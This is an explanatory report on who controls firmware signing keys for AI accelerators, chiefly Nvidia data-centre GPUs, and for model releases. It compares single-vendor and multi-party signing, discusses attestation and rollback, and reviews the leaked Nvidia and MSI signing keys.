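# Who Can Sign: Single-Vendor and Multi-Party Control of the Keys for AI Chip Firmware and Model Releases

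## What a signing key controls in a chip or a model release

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and runs its hardware. AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models, will generally run firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature. Whoever can produce that signature can change what every chip of that type does, including chips that left the factory years ago. Usually the chip's maker can do this without anyone else's approval, but a chip could instead require several parties to approve new firmware before accepting it. Some publishers of AI models now sign their model files too, although a signature gives less control there.

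### Hashes, keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a hash doesn't prove who made the file. To prove that, the publisher creates two numbers, a signing key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that can go to everyone. The publisher computes the hash *h* of a firmware file and then a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*). The device computes the hash for itself and runs Verify(*pk*, *h*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with *sk* made *s* for exactly that *h*. Knowing *pk* does not help anyone forge *s*.

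Memfault's *Secure firmware updates with code signing*, a tutorial from a device-update company, implements code signing on a small microcontroller. The build process adds a 64-byte signature to the firmware's header, and engineers write the public key into the code that checks the signature. The device will run any firmware that verifies against that key, whether or not it came from the manufacturer.

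### One update, from source code to boot

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by staff of the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, describes how a firmware release usually goes. Developers keep the source code in a version control system, and a build system turns it into the binary file that the chip will run. During development they sign with test keys, which products in the field do not accept. When a version is ready to ship, one or more approvers examine it and send it, with their approval, to a signing system, which verifies the approvals and signs with the production key. According to the white paper, one organisation typically controls firmware development, the approvals, the signing system and the code on the device that checks the signature.

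The production key normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. An HSM makes the key very hard to copy. It does much less to stop someone from using it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, makes this point in a specification for small connected devices, the IETF's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)*: an attacker who breaks into an online server that has access to the HSM can sign updates as if he owned the key, which never leaves its box. (Some engineers also use "HSM" for a security block inside a chip, as Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, do for cars. That block checks signatures on firmware, whereas the signer's HSM makes them.)

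The publisher often signs a manifest, a small file that contains the firmware's hash, the type of device it is for and a sequence number. One signature then covers both the manifest and the firmware. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) explains that the device validates the manifest, fetches the firmware, verifies it, stores it and restarts. Since the protection travels with the files, it hardly matters whether they arrive on a USB stick or from a third party's download server.

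The chip checks its firmware again when it restarts, a process called secure boot. It first runs the boot ROM, code that the factory builds into the chip and that nobody can alter later. The ROM reads a public key, or a hash of one, from fuses, which are memory elements that the maker can set once and never reset. The ROM uses the key to check the next stage of firmware before running it, that stage checks the one after, and so on. The ROM and the fused key together form the root of trust. According to the signing consultancy Encryption Consulting, fusing the key prevents anyone from replacing this chain of trust in the field.

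Attackers can sometimes get past secure boot without the signing key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how AI chips could enforce rules on their own use, describe the most common physical attack. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that an unprotected chip accepts code it should have refused. This requires physical access to the chip, whereas someone with the signing key can sign firmware that the whole fleet will accept, without touching the hardware.

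### Dealing with signatures that are still valid

Signatures do not expire by themselves, so firmware from three years ago with a well-known security hole still verifies, and an attacker may want to install it. Rollback protection guards against this by storing a minimum version number in the chip's secure memory and rejecting anything older. The IETF specification describes a gap in this protection. A device that has been offline for a long time does not have the current minimum, so an attacker can offer it firmware that is newer than what it runs but old enough to be vulnerable. An accelerator that has spent two years in a warehouse would have this problem. An expiry date in the manifest helps if the chip has a clock that the attacker cannot set.

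Revocation, which means withdrawing a key so that devices stop accepting its signatures, is harder, especially when the key is fused into the chip. The standard remedy is to use the root key only to certify lesser keys, which do the everyday signing and which the company can replace after a theft. The root key itself remains a problem, because fixing it in place to stop attackers from replacing it also stops the owner from doing so, and no design entirely avoids this tradeoff. Cooper and colleagues advise against making the keys at the bottom of the chain permanent, because if the matching secret key leaked, the platform would remain vulnerable with no means of repair. Medam and Bruce describe the same tension in cars, which may run for 10 to 20 years on root keys fixed at manufacture, with little secure memory and a fixed set of slots for keys.

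Attestation lets an outsider find out what a chip is running. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. For an accelerator, the evidence would be a report of its firmware and settings, signed with a key inside the chip. The report identifies the firmware, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it does anything objectionable. The chip's maker usually vouches for the attestation key as well, so the report gives little assurance to someone who distrusts the maker.

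### Four powers

Control over signing amounts to four powers, and a scheme that shares one of them can easily leave the other three where they were.

Most obviously, a signing key gives its holder the power to approve a release. Under the IETF specification, a firmware update "is, by definition, remote code execution". If the trusted party sends out bad firmware, the device has limited protection, because its defences mostly check that the firmware came from that party.

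The party that holds the signing key can also refuse to sign. If the maker of an ordinary chip stops signing updates, the chip keeps working, but its firmware bugs go unfixed. Refusal has a much larger effect when firmware needs regular renewal. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible modification of existing accelerators under which a chip would need occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep operating. Under that scheme, a signer could disable chips by not renewing their authorisation.

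A signing authority can also expire or revoke what it approved earlier, by putting an end date in the manifest, raising the minimum version or withdrawing a key. An owner who preferred last year's firmware then cannot return to it. Because some firms stop issuing updates, the IETF specification recommends that the last valid firmware for a device have no expiry date.

Control also includes the power to change who may sign in future. The IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), a draft of the document that Moran edited, calls this role the Trust Provisioning Authority. The authority distributes the keys and permissions that devices use, and it can delegate the right to install, update or delete them. A manufacturer may take the role itself and keep full control of updates.

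This power matters most because whoever has it can acquire the others. Memfault's instructions for replacing a compromised key involve only a few steps. Engineers generate a new key pair, put the new public key in the component that installs updates, and sign that component with the old key, which devices still trust. They then sign the remaining components with only the new key, and once those are installed, the old key no longer works. An attacker with the old key could follow the same steps, and the device could not distinguish the takeover from routine maintenance.

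*Public Keys*, a documentation page from the chipmaker Microchip, cites the usual safeguard, a NIST rule that a system's key store and signature-checking algorithm may change only through an authenticated update or a secure local update. This rule keeps outsiders from making changes, but anyone who can authenticate an update can still rewrite both the list of keys and the code that checks signatures, unless the design adds a further requirement for that kind of update.

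Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents a working bootloader (the program that checks and starts the main firmware) for a common microcontroller. It accepts an update only if enough of the project's maintainers have signed it. In a discussion of the design, a listener asked what would stop firmware signed by two maintainers from overwriting the bootloader and the keys inside it, including the vendor's. Tolkachev conceded that the bootloader cannot keep exclusive control over write protection on that microcontroller, so malicious firmware with enough privileges can bypass that protection. The design assumed that the holders of the vendor and maintainer keys wanted the same thing.

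Suppose parties with conflicting interests share control of a chip that requires two of three signatures for ordinary firmware but accepts a new bootloader on the vendor's signature alone. The vendor can then sign a bootloader that requires only one signature, and so control the chip by itself. The security of the arrangement therefore depends on the smallest set of signers who can get new code onto the chip by any route. One remedy is to put the signing rule in ROM and fuses, but then it can never be corrected. Another is to use hardware that keeps ordinary firmware from accessing the keys, and to require stricter approval for any update that affects the rules. Petrie and Aarne want updates to require approval from enough pre-specified stakeholders, with different stakeholders for different types of update, and they note that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones.

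### How a unilateral change comes about

A unilateral change is a change to the firmware, the boot rules or the list of signers that one party can make alone. That party may not have chosen the change. Cooper and colleagues list theft of the signing key, insiders, and intrusions into the development or signing systems among the threats. A company can also openly decide on an unwelcome change, or a government can order one. How much a second signer helps depends on the cause and on whether that signer works for the same company.

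| Cause | Second approver inside the company | Second signer outside it, with a separate key |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Stops a thief who has one approver's credentials, but not one who has the key | Stops it unless the thief gets both keys |
| Dishonest employee | Stops it unless two people collude | Stops it |
| Decision by management | No help, since management instructs both | Stops it if the outsider is free to refuse |
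| Government order | No help | Stops it only if the same government cannot compel the outsider |
| Compromised build | Helps only if the approver checks the file independently | The same |

The IETF specification counts a decision by management as a threat, which security engineers do not always do. Under the heading "unapproved firmware", it gives the example of an owner who bought a device for features A, B and C and then receives an update from the manufacturer that removes A, on which a safety-critical system may depend. If anyone other than the owner or the owner's operator can modify the device's behaviour without approval, the specification classifies this as an elevation of privilege, the same category as a break-in. A manufacturer might reply that owners who can block updates will also block security fixes, and that is a real drawback of giving them a veto.

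In a compromised build, malware on a developer's computer or in the signing service swaps the binary just before someone signs it, so the malicious file gets a genuine signature. Adding signers doesn't help if they all receive the file from the same build system, because each will approve the same malware. This is called blind signing, when signers approve something they have not been able to inspect independently. For high-risk deployments, the IETF specification recommends preparing manifests in an environment protected from interference, such as a computer with no network connection, and says that a networked computer attached to an HSM does not qualify. Reproducible builds are a more thorough solution, in which each signer compiles the source code separately and compares the results bit for bit. Someone still has to read the source code, which a chip company may not want to show to outsiders.

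### Three arrangements that look alike

People use "multi-party signing" for at least three different things.

In the most common form of multi-party control, a hardware security module (HSM) holds one key and signs after several people approve. Cooper and colleagues suggest that companies consider requiring two people to approve code for signing, which is good protection against a rogue employee. But the company counts the approvals on its own premises. The chip receives one ordinary signature, which would be the same if the company dropped the rule.

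With a multisignature, the device itself counts the signatures. Each party signs with its own key, and the device holds *n* public keys and accepts an update only if it has valid signatures for at least *k* of them. Moran gives the example of critical infrastructure, where a device may reject firmware unless both the firmware's author and the device's operator have signed it. The keys can carry different rights. In the IETF specification, one party can hold a right of "authorship" and another a right of "qualification", and a device can require both.

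The choice of *k* determines how many parties can block an update as well as how many must sign it. When *k* of *n* parties must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block an update by refusing. With two of two, either party has a veto, and losing one key ends all updates. With two of three, any two parties can sign an update or block one. With one of two, either party can release firmware alone, which makes the system easier to run but gives attackers a second key to steal.

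A threshold signature also needs *k* of *n* parties, but they jointly compute a single signature that looks like any other. NIST (2026), in a call for designs, defines a threshold scheme as one that computes an operation such as signing in a distributed manner while the secret key "is or becomes" shared out among the parties. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a conference talk on that call, stresses in its abstract that the parties never reconstruct the key. Existing chips can check the result without modification. But because the chip checks one signature against one public key, neither the chip nor its owner can determine whether five organisations took part or one. The words "or becomes" in NIST's definition also allow for a key that existed whole before it was split, in which case whoever held it then may have kept a copy.

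Threshold signatures and multisignatures give similar protection against theft. They differ considerably for parties who distrust each other, because an outsider can check a multisignature's signing rule on the device but has to trust the group's account of how it divides the key for a threshold signature.

### Why model files are different

A released AI model consists mostly of very large files of numbers, called weights, plus some code and configuration. A publisher can hash and sign these files just as it would firmware, but there is no boot ROM to check the signature. The program that loads the weights runs on the user's computer and usually loads them without requiring a signature check, and the user can remove any check it does include. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction between firmware under secure boot and ordinary software, which people can easily modify or replace.

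The four powers are therefore weaker. Approval only confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, which is valuable to a hospital or bank that wants to know its copy has not been altered. Withholding a signature does not stop the file from running, and revoking one does not affect copies people have already downloaded. A change in the list of signers affects only those who check the list.

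The mathematics does not require this. Moran notes that the update architecture can manage the delivery of arbitrary data as well as firmware. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can make its servers refuse unsigned weights, and in principle a chip could refuse them too. That would require a check that the person running the model cannot remove. The check would most likely be in firmware, so whoever signs the firmware would also have final control over which models the chip accepts.

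### The questions to ask of any arrangement

Four questions separate one arrangement from another better than the number of signatures does:

1. Who can sign alone?
2. Who can block a signature?
3. Who can change the list of signers?
4. Who would notice?

For a chip under single-vendor custody, the answer to the first three questions is the vendor. An accelerator board may involve several vendors because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, different manufacturers make components on the same board. The questions then need to be asked for each component.

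Whoever controls a signing key could also secretly sign a special firmware version for one customer's chips. A vendor that ships bad firmware to everyone will probably hear about it, because customers compare notes and researchers take updates apart. But a version made for one customer verifies like any other, and that customer may have no reason to look. Attestation could reveal the odd version, but only if there is a trustworthy list of the versions that should exist. A transparency log, a public append-only record of releases, can supply that list. The log cannot prevent the vendor from signing a secret version, but it makes that version harder to hide if devices refuse firmware missing from the log or if someone outside the company checks attested versions against it.

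## Nvidia data-centre GPUs: one company holds the keys

Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator), which many AI companies use to train and run their models. Its recent data-centre chips belong to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, or the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a start-up process that runs only firmware with Nvidia's signature. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

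The restriction applies to the owner too. Red Hat (2026), a software company whose products run on these servers, explains that the GPU checks its firmware for tampering by the device's owner. Someone who buys an H100 can choose among the versions Nvidia has signed, but cannot run her own or remove a feature she dislikes.

### From power-on to a working GPU

Nvidia has not published a full specification of how these chips start. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of an H100 server by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They intercepted the messages between the chip and Nvidia's driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU, and compared them with Nvidia's patents and talks. They could not watch the chip's firmware directly because it is closed-source.

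On some boards, a separate chip called the external root of trust acts first. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. According to an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, this chip controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, handles updates to that memory, and authenticates the firmware for the GPU's own security processor. It also has its own firmware, since Dell's *PowerEdge* support page gives instructions for H100 server owners when an update to that firmware fails.

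The GPU's own security processor is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. The ROM also authenticates the FSP's firmware, so on a board with an external chip the firmware has to pass two checks. Nvidia signs the firmware, and none of these accounts mentions a second signer.

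The FSP then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the chip. The GSP's firmware comes from the driver's files on the server and reaches the chip in four steps:

1. The driver copies two firmware files into the server's ordinary memory. One is a small first-stage program and the other is the main GSP firmware.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first-stage program, its hash, a signature and a public key.
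3. The FSP copies the program, verifies the signature and runs the program.
4. The first-stage program copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

A hostile driver gains little from handling these files, because the signature check fails if it alters them. However, the message in step 2 also includes the public key. If the FSP trusted any key it received this way, an attacker could sign firmware with his own key and send the matching public key. The chip must therefore have some way to recognise Nvidia's key, but the Linux documentation does not describe it. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* page describes one for a different product, the BlueField network card, whose ROM hashes the key it receives and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses. The GPU probably does something similar.

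The last processor, SEC2, handles encrypted data, and sources disagree about its role in start-up. The forum engineer says the GSP starts SEC2, while Gu and colleagues find signs in the driver's code that on Blackwell SEC2 can start the GSP instead. The Linux documentation omits SEC2 from its account of start-up for both generations. The handoff happens inside the chip, where nobody outside Nvidia can see it.

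| Firmware for | Who signs it | What checks it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, where fitted | Not stated | Not stated | Forum answers and Dell's page show only that it exists and takes updates |
| FSP | Nvidia | External chip, where fitted, and the FSP's boot ROM | Nvidia white paper and forum answers |
| GSP, first stage | Nvidia | FSP | Linux kernel documentation, and driver code that Gu and colleagues studied |
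| GSP, main firmware | Nvidia | First-stage program | The same |
| SEC2 | Nvidia | Unclear | White paper for the signer; conflicting accounts of the order |

### Two kinds of firmware, and some settings

An owner who wants to control what runs on a GPU has to watch two sources of firmware. An answer in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the GPU's small processors run some firmware, known as the VBIOS, from flash memory and some that the driver loads.

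Owners install the flash firmware themselves. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers a complete server that Nvidia sells, gives the steps: download a package from a support website, install it with a command-line tool or over the server's management network, and switch the power off and on. Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for the same server confirms that firmware does not download automatically. People who bought an H100 in another company's server may have to ask that company for the update, as customers in the thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU* did when their VBIOS was too old for the features they wanted.

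Driver-loaded firmware is easier to miss because it usually comes with the driver. Someone who installs a new driver to get a software feature may also get new GPU firmware without running a firmware update.

The Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs", stored settings that control features such as memory error correction and the links between GPUs. Software can change them through the FSP without a firmware update. Signed firmware could therefore contain a dormant setting that alters the chip's behaviour later, with no new signature to examine. The documentation gives examples of knobs but no complete list, and it does not explain who may change each one.

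### What attestation proves

Nvidia built attestation for these GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company operating the server. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. Before sending anything, the customer wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware.

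The evidence starts with a device identity key, a secret unique to each GPU that Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. A chain of certificates connects this key to a root certificate that Nvidia controls. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and hashes of certain firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Changing that firmware should produce a different attestation key, which makes it harder to pass off altered firmware as the version it replaced.

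A program called a verifier then does the checking, usually inside the customer's virtual machine. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, and substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate in case the driver supplied a fake. It checks with Nvidia's online status service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Next it fetches the attestation report and checks the report's signature. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. Finally, the verifier downloads the expected hashes for that VBIOS and driver version from Nvidia's reference service, checks Nvidia's signature on those files, and compares them with the hashes in the report. Nvidia also offers a remote verification service as part of its attestation suite.

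The sources do not agree on which processor signs the report. Nvidia's patents point to SEC2, a 2023 talk by the company points to the FSP, and the forum engineer says a section of the GSP does it. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not matter for security, because both are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway. That is reasonable for someone who trusts Nvidia, but an auditor who doesn't would want to know which processor's code to read.

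The attestation report also does not check Nvidia's kernel driver directly. The person who asked about "driver" measurements had modified the driver, loaded it, and found that attestation still passed. The reply was that Nvidia's attestation covers the firmware the driver loads. The customer has to verify the driver itself as part of the virtual machine.

The bigger limitation is that Nvidia supplies the reference values used to check its own firmware. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the same study, point out that secure boot shows firmware to be authentic and signed but cannot guarantee that it has no vulnerabilities. They present attestation as the remedy, since it can confirm that the firmware is up to date and the settings are correct. But if Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden performance limit and published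 matching hashes in its reference files, every certificate and comparison would still pass. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that attestation lets a server's operator confirm that its hardware vendors "did the right thing", but when the vendor both signs the firmware and publishes the reference values, a correct report confirms only that the firmware is what the vendor intended.

Attestation still protects customers from parties other than Nvidia, such as a cloud operator who installs an old VBIOS with a known security hole. It also gives a little protection against Nvidia, since customers could compare hashes to look for a secret version made for one of them. They would have to compare hashes from the same GPU model, because Nvidia issues different firmware for different models. The release notes for its confidential computing software list one minimum VBIOS version for the H100 and H200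 and two others for the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market (Nvidia, 2025). Someone would also have to collect the hashes, since Nvidia's reference service could send different files to different customers.

The status service lets Nvidia later withdraw its approval of a GPU. If the service began reporting a GPU's certificate as revoked, the GPU would fail attestation even though nothing on it had changed. According to the release notes, a GPU in full confidential mode accepts no work until somebody sets a "ready" bit, but users can set that bit by hand. A customer could therefore keep using the GPU, but without the assurance that was the reason for using confidential mode. GPUs in ordinary mode do not need the check.

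### Suppose Nvidia signs an update that slows the chip

If Nvidia released firmware that halved the speed of certain calculations, by choice or under government order, owners of existing GPUs would have more ways to respond than the signing arrangement suggests, at least for a while.

If the limit is in the flash firmware, an owner can avoid it by not installing the new version, and the GPU keeps running the old one. For rented cloud servers, the operator makes that decision for its customers. If the limit is in firmware that the driver loads, whoever chooses the driver can keep the old one. With confidential computing, the customer chooses, because the customer's virtual machine includes the driver and its firmware.

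The drawbacks of refusing firmware updates grow as fixes accumulate. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a VBIOS flaw in Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards that could let someone with tenant access to a GPU cause a denial of service. The flaw affected firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, and owners needed 1.6.0 or later to remove it. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a fault that made Blackwell GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous use. An owner who had stopped updating before that fix would presumably have to schedule restarts every two months.

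Nvidia could also put the limit in the same package as a security fix. Owners of a DGX B200 have to flash the whole GPU tray at once, including the switches between the GPUs. For the newer B300, Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* describe a single update that covers the VBIOS, the switches and the external root-of-trust chips. There is no procedure for installing only the security patch.

Attestation would not reveal the limit, for the reasons above, so the owner would have to rely mostly on their own tests. The owner could update a few machines, benchmark them before and after, and hold back the rest of the fleet. This would catch a limit that is always active but could miss one that starts on a particular date, or only when thousands of GPUs work together. A slowdown is also harder to investigate in confidential mode, because the GPU disables its performance counters to prevent them from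 leaking information. A developer mode turns them back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

Whether an owner can return to older firmware depends on the product and the version. Nvidia's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* instructs DGX H100 owners to set a flag called ForceUpdate on the server's management controller, install the older package, and clear the flag. The flag presumably does not affect the signature checks inside the GPU, so Nvidia must still have signed the older package.

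Nvidia does not support downgrading Hopper boards from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for users of the confidential modes, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. The August 2025 release notes made 1.8.0 the minimum for those modes on the H100 and H200, so customers who wanted that release for confidential computing had to install firmware with no supported way back. The matrix does not say whether the chip would refuse 1.7.1 or whether Nvidia merely won't help if something breaks, which is the main question for an owner trying to escape a bad update.

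The restriction on the DGX B200 is narrower but more explicit. Rolling back from version 26.07.1 fails for the retimer, a component that cleans up signals between chips, even though its firmware is identical across versions. Nvidia calls this a design limitation. The same release included security updates for the B200's GPU boards, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, so owners who installed them could no longer return to the previous package without the retimer rollback failing.

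Updates to driver-loaded firmware should be easier to reverse. The GPU loads this firmware again at every start, so reinstalling the old driver would normally restore the old firmware. Nvidia could prevent this by releasing flash firmware that rejects older driver-loaded files, but the owner would have to install that flash firmware first.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in data-centre GPUs, makes it easier for owners of its older Instinct MI200 accelerators to return to earlier firmware. Its tool contains the original firmware and five later updates, and owners can roll back to the version they specify (AMD, 2025). They have more versions to choose from, but AMD supplies all of them.

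So Nvidia would struggle to slow down GPUs whose owners never update the firmware, though those owners would also miss out on bug fixes. But new GPUs could leave the factory with the limit installed and no earlier version to return to.

Nvidia is therefore the answer to the first three of the four questions, except that owners can keep an update off their own machines. They cannot stop Nvidia from releasing it or make Nvidia release a version without the limit. No public document gives owners any say over which keys the GPU accepts. On the fourth question, customers would soon notice a general slowdown in their benchmarks, but might not notice one aimed at a single customer.

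Nvidia divides these powers differently in some other products. In its computers for cars, according to Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* page, the minimum firmware version is the sum of two sets of fuses, one belonging to Nvidia and one to the device manufacturer. On its small embedded boards, customers keep their own signing keys. When a customer asked in the forum thread *HSM image signing* how to sign without exposing his private keys, the reply was that the device's security depended on how securely he kept them. Nvidia's sole control of its data-centre GPUs is therefore at least partly a product choice.

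### What Nvidia has published about its own controls

Outsiders cannot veto a signature, so they depend on how carefully Nvidia controls signing internally. Nvidia has published very little about those controls. It describes a security development lifecycle that covers its products from planning to operations and requires reviews at each phase. Its *Security and Compliance* page lists external assessments, including SOC 2, an annual audit of a company's security controls by an outside firm.

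Neither page covers GPU firmware keys. Nvidia does not appear to have disclosed who can use those keys, how many people must approve a release, whether they are stored in HSMs, or what would happen if one leaked. It may well have strict rules, and companies often keep such details private to avoid helping attackers. But customers cannot check the rules or find out if they change. The question has some urgency because thieves obtained Nvidia's signing certificates for Windows drivers in 2022.

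Nvidia has also made a public promise in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it argues that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. This promise is a policy, and the chip would accept firmware signed by Nvidia even if it broke that policy.

### The case for a single signer

The best practical argument for single-vendor custody is speed. When someone finds a security flaw in GPU firmware, the company that wrote the code can fix it, test it and sign the new version without waiting for anyone else. A careful outside signer would need time to examine each release, and unpatched GPUs would stay exposed until then. An emergency procedure could shorten the delay, but a dishonest vendor could claim that any release was an emergency.

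Responsibility is also clearer with one signer, because customers know which company to call when an update breaks their GPUs. With several signers, each could blame the others. This argument is stronger for repairs than for compensation, because the legal notice in Nvidia's release notes limits its liability to what its terms of sale allow, however many parties sign.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to sharing. A second signer who could not read the source code would not know what they were approving, and Nvidia has good commercial reasons not to show its firmware to competitors, large customers or foreign governments. It could let a small group of reviewers work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, but the value of their approval would depend on how much they were allowed to see and how independent they were.

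Another argument for a single signer is that it leaves fewer parties to attack. This is true if each party can sign alone, or if each holds a copy of the source code, which could leak. If the chip requires both signatures, adding a second party makes updates harder to forge but easier to block.

The remaining argument for keeping Nvidia's signature compulsory is that it protects people who rent GPUs. Confidential computing is meant to keep customers' data private even if whoever runs the server is malicious and tries to install doctored firmware to read it. If owners could sign firmware by themselves, a cloud company could sign and install such firmware, and attestation would have to treat each owner's firmware as a separate case. Tenants would be just as well protected if the chip required the owner's signature as well as Nvidia's. Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, takes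 this approach.

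## Vendor keys that leaked: Nvidia, MSI and PKfail

A company that doesn't share control of its signing keys is solely responsible for protecting them, and several hardware makers have failed to do so. The best-documented failures involve PCs and servers rather than AI accelerators. But PCs also check firmware signatures at start-up, and their makers have the same trouble replacing a leaked key.

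### Nvidia, 2022: keys for Windows drivers

Nvidia learned on 23 February 2022 that intruders had broken into its systems, according to a company statement in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). The intruders, a group called Lapsus$, claimed to have a terabyte of data and published about 20 gigabytes of it. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that the published files included two certificates for signing drivers and other Windows programs. A certificate only ties a public key to a company's name, but the thieves evidently had the matching signing keys too, because malware with Nvidia's signature appeared within days.

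Nothing in these reports suggests that a GPU would accept firmware signed with those keys. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia release new firmware to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its GeForce RTX 30 gaming cards, according to Digital Trends. If the group could have signed GPU firmware itself, it would have had less need to make this demand, although it might not have known how to write the firmware.

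In its *Security Notice* (2022), Nvidia said both certificates had expired. One was valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. However, Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain expired certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) applies this exception only to the older certificate. But the rule it quotes depends on the date of issue, and the newer certificate became valid two days before the cutoff, so both seem to qualify.

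Revoking the certificates would not have solved the problem either, because the part of Windows that checks drivers does not enforce revocation, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. Windows 10 from build 1607 onwards is stricter if Secure Boot is on, so the danger was mainly to older systems. IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* advised administrators to write their own blocking policies. There is no count of affected products, because the malware did not need an Nvidia product to run.

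### MSI, 2023: keys for firmware

MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, suffered a ransomware attack in early April 2023. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the attackers asked for $4 million and began publishing the stolen data when MSI did not pay. On 4 May, Alex Matrosov, founder of the firmware security company Binarly, announced that the data included private keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives the following counts.

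| Type of key | Keys leaked | Products affected | Can the maker revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware image signing | 27 | 57 MSI products | Yes, but slowly |
| Intel Boot Guard | 4 | 116 MSI devices | No |
| Intel OEM key | 1 | 14 devices from several makers | Unclear |

Binarly has published two figures for the number of products affected by the Boot Guard leak. Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak* also gave 116 in May 2023, but Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gives 166, with no explanation of the difference. It is also uncertain which other makers the leak affected. Binarly named Supermicro, which makes servers, but Supermicro said in PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked* that its products were not affected.

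Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks the start of a PC's firmware before the processor runs it. It works in four steps:

1. The PC's maker writes the hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset.
2. At start-up, the hardware uses this hash to recognise the root key, which verifies a file called the Key Manifest. The manifest contains the hash of a second public key.
3. The second key verifies another file, the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.
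4. The processor runs that block if its hash matches.

The attackers published the private keys for both manifests, so anyone can now produce valid signatures at both levels. MSI cannot replace the root key's hash because it is stored in fuses that cannot be reset. If only the second key had leaked, MSI could have used the root key to sign a new Key Manifest with a replacement, though it would also have needed a way to make machines reject the old manifest.

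Replacing a certificate is much easier, at least in principle. The company that issued it adds it to a revocation list, and computers that check the list stop accepting it, with no change to their hardware. A PC that has just been switched on usually has no network connection to fetch such a list, so it relies on what is already in its memory and fuses. A chip designer can include spare fuses for replacement keys, but only before the chip leaves the factory.

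Kaspersky's *MSI leak* estimates that the image-signing keys could remain a problem for months or years, until MSI revokes them and owners install the updates. It finds no way to revoke the Boot Guard keys, so owners have to rely on other protection until they stop using the machines. In their 2025 scan, Matrosov and Pagani found newly released firmware that still used leaked Boot Guard keys. This is unsurprising because a machine with a leaked root key in its fuses will not accept a different key, even from its maker.

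Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* cites researchers who signed modified firmware with the leaked keys and installed it on an MSI device. But when Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website in 2023, it found no sign that the attackers had inserted malicious code.

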